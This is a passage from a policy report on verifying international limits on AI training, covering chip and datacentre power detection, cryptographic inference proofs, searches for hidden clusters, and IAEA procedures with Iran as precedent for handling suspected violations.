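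Chips also measure their own power use and temperature, which would save inspectors from installing probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 98.2%, but detection fell to 42.6% for the most difficult. The larger problem is that the operator's software reports these measurements, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones. Using the inspectorate's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to guard the probe.

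#### Recognising permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, which avoids the difficulty of training on disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The operator declares what its chips will do, the inspectorate records the electric current while they do it, and the detector flags anything that looks different.

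Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of an AI chip's electrical current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. A detector using these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of forbidden training, including training he disguised in five ways. When he alternated hidden training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

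That would be a good result for one chip, but a site with 100,000 chips would have a serious problem at the same rate:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms per hour

This is about three alarms every second. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because a single alarm is very little evidence. A standard 95% interval for the whole site runs from about 300 to 63,000 alarms per hour.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by responding only when many chips raise an alarm together. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, about ten chips would raise one in any three-second period. A forbidden run on 32,000 chips would set off thousands of alarms in the same period, and even a run on 320 chips would stand out. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but every chip might start to look unusual at once if the operator installed new software across the site.

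The recording of permitted work is also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would notice that mistake immediately. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would have to verify the recorded work by another method, such as re-running it, and repeat this whenever the permitted work changed.

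#### Measuring the whole site

An inspector could look for AI training with a single meter on the building's power supply, which would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In most large training runs the chips work in step, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. On simulated data with at least two meter readings per second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If that rate applies to each five-minute observation, a site would have about three false alarms a day, which inspectors could realistically follow up.

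Only one of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried defeated the method. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. The researchers have not yet shown that these results hold at a real data centre, where many customers' jobs and the cooling system share the same power supply.

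Power readings reveal less than network traffic does, and *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that this could make them more acceptable to rival states. But researchers have used detailed physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure and even its weights. Taking readings less often would reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors could agree to record much less detail.

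### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without anyone re-running the model or trusting the chip. Anthropic released a prototype of such a system, called FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. The operator can then prove that a particular reply came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

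Anthropic tested it on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results for one H100:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
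| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Preparation for each model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's comparison, FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours on the same model. *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, reports broadly similar speeds after adjusting for model size, although its system does not yet hide the weights.

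Proving every reply would be impractical because each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the reply itself, but inspectors only need a sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 to 9.5% to the site's GPU time. If each of the 300 samples in the earlier example had 1,024 tokens, a single H100 could prove them all in about 47 minutes, and inspectors could check the proofs in less than an hour and a half.

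FlashProve cannot yet check most real services. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many conversations need, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. This avoids the rounding problem but differs from how companies normally run their models. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with this version, and none matched that version's top choice at every position. An operator would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, or inspectors would have to accept a looser match that shows less about where the text came from.

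Inspectors would also need an independent record of which commitment belongs to which approved model, because a valid proof does not show that the model is approved. The proof hides the operator's weights but not the model's design, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

FlashProve's most important limitation for an agreement that limits training is that it proves only inference. A site could produce valid proofs for every reply it sent to customers while thousands of its other chips trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would still need taps, sensors or link limits to account for those chips.

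## How undeclared AI facilities could be found

Inspectors could find every declared cluster compliant while an undeclared one trains a forbidden model. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared uses of chips are described accurately, that those uses obey the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden clusters. A violator needs to evade only one of these checks and would choose the one where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of false records but only 30% of hidden clusters, their chance of catching a careful violator is about 30%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

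### How other regimes look for secret sites

Uranium work leaves a residue that inspectors can detect years later, but AI chips do not. Tiny uranium particles settle on nearby surfaces, and IAEA inspectors collect them by wiping the surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories can tell from a single particle whether the uranium was enriched. In 2003, the IAEA found enriched particles at a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had renovated the building. If an operator emptied a hall after a forbidden AI training run, inspectors might find an oversized power supply and cooling system, but nothing to show what the chips had computed.

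The nuclear test-ban treaty has a network of about 300 stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive particles and gases. The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It can identify tests because few other events resemble a nuclear explosion. A training run is harder to identify because it uses electricity for months, as many factories do.

Satellite images, trade records and human sources would be useful for finding undeclared AI facilities. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, satellite images of the site followed, and IAEA inspectors visited the next year. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper and spent 18 years in prison for doing so. States also pass intelligence to the IAEA, which has to check it because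 the supplying state may want to mislead.

### Which methods need the suspected state's consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into three groups. The first, which includes satellites and espionage, needs little or no access to the suspected state. The second, which includes site inspections, needs that state's approval. The third depends on rules about the chips, such as a requirement to report their location.

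Some methods can work with or without the state's cooperation. An intelligence agency could steal a power company's records to look for unexplained electricity use, or the state could let an inspectorate put meters on the grid. A network of meters would be the closest AI equivalent to the test-ban monitoring stations.

A state with a secret cluster would try to keep inspectors away from it, so the first clue would probably have to come from a method that does not need the state's consent. Inspectors could then ask for access to confirm the suspicion. An agreement can also make the methods that do not need consent work better. Wasil and colleagues point to START, the American-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, as a model for a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. An AI agreement could also forbid operators from hiding cooling equipment under a roof or netting.

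### Power, heat and construction

Cooling equipment is the best sign of a large data centre from above, because it is bulky and usually has to release heat outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign fades as a cluster gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How easily it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
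| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Clymer's was one small study of sites that nobody was trying to hide, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

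Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites. It can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but so does a steelworks. Electricity records have the same problem, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do.

Satellite images of a data center under construction can reveal more than images of the finished building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that images taken before the roof goes on may show the foundations in enough detail to estimate the number of server rows. An operator can avoid being observed this way by installing chips in an existing building.

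### What satellite images have shown so far

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The sites range from under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW. In September 2026, when the database covered 86 sites, they held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half of that computing power was therefore at sites missing from the database, although most operators had no reason to hide them.

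A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the most useful cases for an agreement with China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power supply for computing in August 2026. Water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and coloured smears around the fans led analysts to judge that buildings were operating. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the fan blades are moving. The first building opened about 20 months after land clearing began, which would have given a rival plenty of warning.

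The same case shows how much open research depends on information other than satellite images. Huawei's project began with an official ceremony, and a local government announced that one of the buildings was complete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists news reports and earlier research alongside satellite images as ways of discovering sites. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

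Images are better for checking claims about known sites. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of its Ajman data centre was complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. Estimates of size are less precise. Epoch AI's method, which counts cooling units, put Colossus at 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

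Even a correct estimate of a site's size does not show who is using it. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that deals between AI companies and data centre owners are sometimes secret.

### What could be hidden in existing industry

The forbidden run in the earlier example needs 32,000 H100s, whose servers would draw about 41 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Epoch AI says cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power a data centre's computers need. An average mining site could therefore supply roughly 40,000 to 50,000 H100s, more than enough for the forbidden run. The operator would still have to replace the mining machines and probably the cooling system, which could attract attention.

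A state that had to use less efficient chips would find them harder to hide, because the same run would need more power. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus, it would need about 67 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. This range includes the 32,000 chips in the example. If an agreement relied on satellites alone, the violation it was meant to prevent could therefore go undetected.

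#### Would a cluster be safer under the sea?

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would release up to 200 MW of heat, but a current would spread it through a large volume of water:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

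The water warms by about 0.3°C, assuming a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a current of 0.17 metres per second, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. Sea temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. Satellites would probably detect such a site only in shallow or calm water.

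An undersea facility's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect this, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to inspect the seabed with sonar.

Building and repairing the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can install the power cables the site would need. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Many faults need someone to replace or reconnect a part, so the operator would have to send ships repeatedly or install a lot of spare equipment. Teague and colleagues think a cluster would be easier to hide in a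 mine or an ordinary industrial building.

### Purchases, staff and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track AI chips rather than data centres, since a hidden site needs chips wherever it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips is still about 30 times the number needed for the example run, before counting registry errors or smuggled chips. The figure is an upper limit on what somebody could hide, and it isn't evidence that anyone has hidden chips.

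Purchases of large transformers, chillers and network switches could provide further clues. So could a new fibre connection to a supposedly abandoned factory, or the sudden disappearance of experienced AI researchers from their jobs and conferences. Each has innocent explanations, but several linked to the same site would justify a closer look.

Whistleblowers can report what a facility's computers are used for, which satellites cannot show. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know about a project. If each person independently has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 63% with 500 people and 10% with 50.

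Governments would try to lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to contact the inspectorate and probably somewhere to live abroad. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes that take narrow, non-public reports, which could protect unrelated secrets.

Interviews let inspectors question people who would never volunteer information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees at laboratories and data centres and question them about their work. Employees at a declared company may know where missing colleagues or equipment went. But the host state could keep the people who built a secret site away from inspectors.

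### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with the technical checks described earlier. They propose six layers, each of which would ideally cover all four verification tasks without relying on the others:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips produce themselves | A state may not trust the chip maker, and current chips may be insecure |
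| Network taps | Data that pass between chips | Both sides have to vet and install new devices |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Some people can lie without detection |
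| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and computer intrusions | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

Satellite images and public records are supplements in this scheme because Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

The three technical layers mostly cover chips that inspectors already know about, though they can help find a hidden cluster by showing that chips have left their declared sites. To find chips that were never registered, inspectors depend much more on people and intelligence. These methods also need the least preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

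### How to combine several chances of detection

If layer i has a probability p_i of detecting a violation, and the layers work independently, then

combined detection probability = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

With three layers that each have a 40% chance,

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784

Three fairly weak layers of detection would therefore catch about 78% of violations. This estimate is too high if one deception can defeat several layers. For example, a state could put its cluster in a military bunker with its own power plant and a small, carefully chosen staff. Satellite images might show nothing unusual, the grid operator would have no records, and potential whistleblowers would be few and closely watched.

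Suppose half of all violators can arrange something like this and have no chance of detection. Against the other half, each layer has an 80% chance. The average for each layer is still 40%, but the combined probability is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^3) ≈ 0.50

The regime would miss half of all violations instead of about a fifth. If all three layers always succeeded or failed together, the combined probability of detection would be 40%. An inspectorate should therefore choose layers that a violator would have to defeat in different ways. A second satellite adds little if the cluster is underground, but a record of missing chips might still reveal it.

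### Training spread over many small sites

A state could also avoid building a large cluster by distributing training across smaller sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites exchange updates only occasionally. This makes slow internet links less of a problem, though the model may need more computing to reach the same quality.

Distributed training already works on a smaller scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,700 times as much computation.

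*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, originally left a gap that a developer could exploit by spreading a training run across many small sites. It forbade separate machines to train a model together, but owners had to register a cluster only if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or fast enough links to other chips. If slow links between sites did not reduce training efficiency, about 500 unregistered sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Each site's servers would draw only about 20 kilowatts, so satellite images and power records would be almost useless for finding them.

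MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit is stricter for some older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. A site could hold 50 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s under the original computing limit, but only 16 under the memory limit. In MIRI's simulation, a secret frontier-scale training run costs nearly twice as much and needs five times as many sites when the memory limit is added. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extends published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

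MIRI expects that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that the operation would stay secret. If there were only 500 sites and inspectors had an independent 1% chance of discovering each, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But the owner could claim that the site was harmless, and inspectors might struggle to trace its connections through encrypted traffic. The technicians may not know what the machines are for. The best defence is probably to account for the chips before anyone can disperse them, so that a violator has few to use.

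A state may be able to hide chips in large, known data centres instead of many tiny sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. A government could put 5,000 H100s in each of seven such buildings, and the servers would draw about 6.4 MW per building. Satellite images would show only data centres that were already known, so inspectors would need to trace the missing chips, hear from an insider or get access to the data halls.

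Reinforcement learning could make the hidden part even smaller, because most of its computation is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could run the inference at monitored sites with 95% of its computing power and secretly calculate the model updates with the other 5%. In a run on 32,000 chips, the secret part would be 1,600 chips, whose servers draw about 2 MW. However, the developer would have to keep sending the updated model back to the monitored chips, so inspectors could discover the violation by checking which model those chips were running, even if they never found the secret site.

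## How a suspected violation becomes a finding and a response

An anomaly is something inspectors find that does not match the declaration, such as 1,000 missing chips or cooling towers on a supposedly empty factory. The cause may be a clerical error, a faulty sensor or a violation. An inspection regime needs a procedure for determining the cause and rules about who may act on the result. The IAEA has the longest-running such procedure, and Iran has tested it more severely than any other state still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

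### The IAEA's procedure

A case normally goes through five steps:

1. Inspectors find an anomaly, such as uranium particles at a place the state never declared.
2. The IAEA asks the state for an explanation, and often for documents, interviews or access.
3. If the answers are not credible, the Director General reports this to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
4. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough, and abstentions do not count.
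5. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all states.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and left the report for a later vote. The IAEA's own penalties are weak. It can cut off technical aid, ask for the return of equipment it has supplied and suspend a state's membership rights.

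The work is mostly technical until the Director General reports. Governments then vote, and they can consider alliances, trade and any ongoing negotiations.

### Proof of diversion and failure to verify

Diversion means taking nuclear material out of declared peaceful use, for a weapon or an unknown purpose. To prove it, inspectors would usually have to find the material or a record of where it went. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state without this proof if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

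The IAEA's Board can act without proof of a violation, because otherwise a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out. But the IAEA may also be unable to verify an innocent state's material, for example if a fire destroys the records, so the Board has to consider why verification failed.

The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) compares two such cases. In Ukraine, the IAEA could not check some declared material because of conditions outside the government's control. It still drew a safeguards conclusion for 2025 and found no sign of a proliferation concern, although it withheld its "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material. For several Iranian facilities, it could draw no conclusion about previously declared material.

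An AI agreement would also need to distinguish failure to verify compliance from proof of a violation. Inspectors may find that 1,000 chips are missing without learning what the chips computed. Failure to verify would probably be the more common finding. It could justify more frequent inspections or a limit on new chips, while proof of a forbidden training run would justify heavier penalties.

### How the OPCW's procedure differs

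The OPCW's Executive Council needs the votes of 28 of its 41 members, a two-thirds majority, for substantive decisions, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council can give a state a deadline to correct a problem and pass the case to the conference of all parties. The conference can suspend the state's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021, recommend joint measures against it and refer grave cases to the United Nations. No member has a veto inside the OPCW, but only the Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country.

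### Iran from 2003 to June 2025

In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored the material. The Board took almost two years to call this non-compliance. Iran was negotiating with Britain, France and Germany for much of that time, and in November 2004 it agreed to suspend enrichment. The Board made its finding in September 2005, after Iran restarted part of the suspended work. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), also noted good progress in correcting the original breaches.

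The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That December the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions, but Iran continued. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

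The second finding was largely about much older work. Since 2019 the IAEA had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles found at undeclared sites. In a report requested by the Board and dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them. The three sites were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one site, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the agency does not know where it went.

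The IAEA Board had already passed five resolutions since 2020 urging Iran to cooperate when it found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). In a separate paragraph of the resolution, the Board found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon, and it again postponed the report to the Security Council.

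### The attacks and the second referral

On the day of that vote, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. The attacks hit seven facilities that held declared nuclear material. The inspectors had left Iran by the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

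Before the attacks, the IAEA had good knowledge of the most sensitive material. It reported in November 2025 that it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors have not seen this uranium since the attacks, so the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge about it.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran allowed 11 inspections between late August and 11 November, all at undamaged facilities. The Board then passed another resolution, which demanded information about the stockpile, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

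On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. That month the IAEA Board complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that Iran had done nothing in a year to remedy its non-compliance. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

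| Date of vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Under the OPCW's voting rule, the IAEA's Board would need 24 of its 35 votes, and only the 2006 referral would have passed. The voting rule can therefore matter as much as the evidence, and negotiators of an AI agreement would have to settle the rule before they know which country's case will come first.

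The Security Council discussed the second referral in October 2026, but Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

By mid-November 2026, the IAEA still could not check its belief that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% was at one site. It also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés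 à l'AIEA* (2026). At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief added that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Two accounts of why inspections stopped

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They cite Grossi's statements that no technical obstacle prevents access and that his inspectors are ready to return. Iran replies that the attacks, and the threat of more, made normal inspections impossible. It also argues that the United States, as a Board member, will learn what inspectors find and could use the information to choose targets. Reuters' *US, European countries urge Iran at IAEA meeting to let inspections resume* (2026) reports both positions.

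Iran also accuses the IAEA of bias. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility led to nearly ten IAEA resolutions, while the Board has not condemned the much larger attacks on Iran (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*).

The attacks cannot have caused the finding of June 2025, which came a day before them and followed years of unanswered questions. But they started the loss of continuity of knowledge, since the IAEA had been able to check the declared stockpile until then. Iran has prolonged that loss by refusing access, and the IAEA maintains that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement. Still, Iran's fear is plausible, because the information the IAEA most wants, the location and condition of the enriched uranium, is also what an attacker would most want.

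The same problem could arise with AI clusters, whose declarations would also help an attacker choose targets. An agreement could forbid attacks on declared sites and restrict who sees the details. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. That promise binds only India and Pakistan, and an AI agreement between two countries would also bind only those two.

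### Why an alarm is not a finding

Suppose an agreement covers 500 AI sites and one of them is breaking the rules. Each month inspectors run a test that detects a violation 90% of the time and gives a false alarm at 2% of innocent sites. On average, the test will produce 0.9 correct alarms and 499 × 0.02 ≈ 10 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is correct is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.98) ≈ 8%

If the inspectorate accused every site that set off an alarm, it would be wrong in about eleven of twelve cases. A follow-up test removes most of these errors. The table assumes that every test has the same error rates and that errors are independent between tests.

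| Tests in a row that indicate a violation | Innocent sites still under suspicion, on average | Chance that the violator is still under suspicion | Chance that a suspected site is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 73% | 99.5% |

Requiring more tests gives the violator more chances to pass one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by making the follow-up more thorough than the first test, which they can do at 11 sites but not at 500.

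Repeating the test that raised the suspicion may add little evidence. If new software makes a site's power use look like training, a second power reading will probably give the same false alarm. Re-running a sample of the work or visiting the site would be better, because neither relies on power readings. The operator's explanation is also useful if it includes details inspectors can check.

How much an alarm proves also depends on how likely a violation was beforehand, and rivals will disagree about that. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular Chinese site is cheating, while a Chinese official puts it at 1 in 10,000. After one alarm, the American should be about 83% sure of a violation and the Chinese official less than 1% sure. After three independent tests that all indicate a violation, the American should be over 99.9% sure and the Chinese official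 about 90% sure. So follow-up checks can bring two governments close to agreement even if their initial suspicions differ greatly, provided both trust the error rates.

### How fast a response has to be

Breakout time is how long a violator needs from the start of a violation to the result the agreement was meant to prevent. An inspection regime can stop that result only if

detection time + judgement time + response time < breakout time

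Suppose inspectors meet the one-month timeliness goal for the 90-day training run used in earlier examples, then follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for a challenge inspection. Detection takes up to 30 days. Notice and negotiation over access can take 5 days, and the inspection can take 3.5. Inspectors then have up to 30 days to complete their final report. Together, these steps can take 68.5 days, which leaves 21.5 for governments to reach a decision and make the operator stop.

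Even a response on day 80 would come late, because the operator would already have a model with almost nine-tenths of its planned training and could copy the weights and finish the run elsewhere. A violator with four times as many chips would finish before the month allowed for detection had passed.

Sensors might cut detection time from a month to a day or so, and a preliminary report could replace the final one. Judgement by governments would then probably be the slowest step. After the June 2025 finding on Iran, 454 days passed before the referral, enough time for five consecutive 90-day training runs. In Iran's first case, 22 months passed between the Director General's report and the Board's finding, and another 15 months before the first UN sanctions.

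Iran's breakout time was much shorter than any of these periods. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Building the bomb would have taken longer, probably months, so there might still have been time for a response. But the IAEA would have needed much faster votes to produce a response in time.

### Possible responses for AI clusters

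An AI agreement could save time by deciding in advance what happens after an alarm. The most direct way is an automatic trigger, like the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for inspections. At the error rates above, such a trigger would lead to about 11 inspections a month across 500 sites, which seems manageable. An automatic penalty would be much worse, because it would punish about ten innocent operators a month. Operators would also learn where the trigger was set and could try to stay just below it.

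If governments agreed on a graduated series of responses in advance, penalties would come only after further checks. For example, an operator might have two days to explain an alarm and a week to admit inspectors. If it refused, its country would lose the right to import chips, and later other rights under the agreement. Governments would find it easier to apply penalties they had already accepted, and an honest operator would have time to clear up a mistake.

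A violator can use each deadline to gain time, or cooperate just enough to avoid the next penalty. The US policy on end-use checks described earlier allows 60 days before the first listing and another 60 before the stricter one. A violator that started a 90-day training run at the beginning of the first period could finish it before the stricter listing.

#### Suspending the supply of chips

Suspending chip deliveries is attractive because so few companies make advanced chips, and a country that missed a year of deliveries could fall far behind. But a suspension would not stop a violator from using chips it already has, such as a hidden cluster of 32,000, so it would mainly deter violations and limit later ones.

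Suspending chip supplies would also affect the parties unequally. The United States and its partners control most of the supply, and China is developing its own. American export controls already deny China many advanced chips, so it has less to lose from a suspension. China might also reasonably suspect that a suspension was meant to help American companies. An agreement that restored some access to chips in return for compliance would give China more to lose, but would also give it more computing power if it cheated.

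#### Switching off a site during an inquiry

A power-down is the only one of these measures that directly stops training. The operator would save a snapshot of its model, inspectors would seal it, and training could resume from the same point if the site were cleared.

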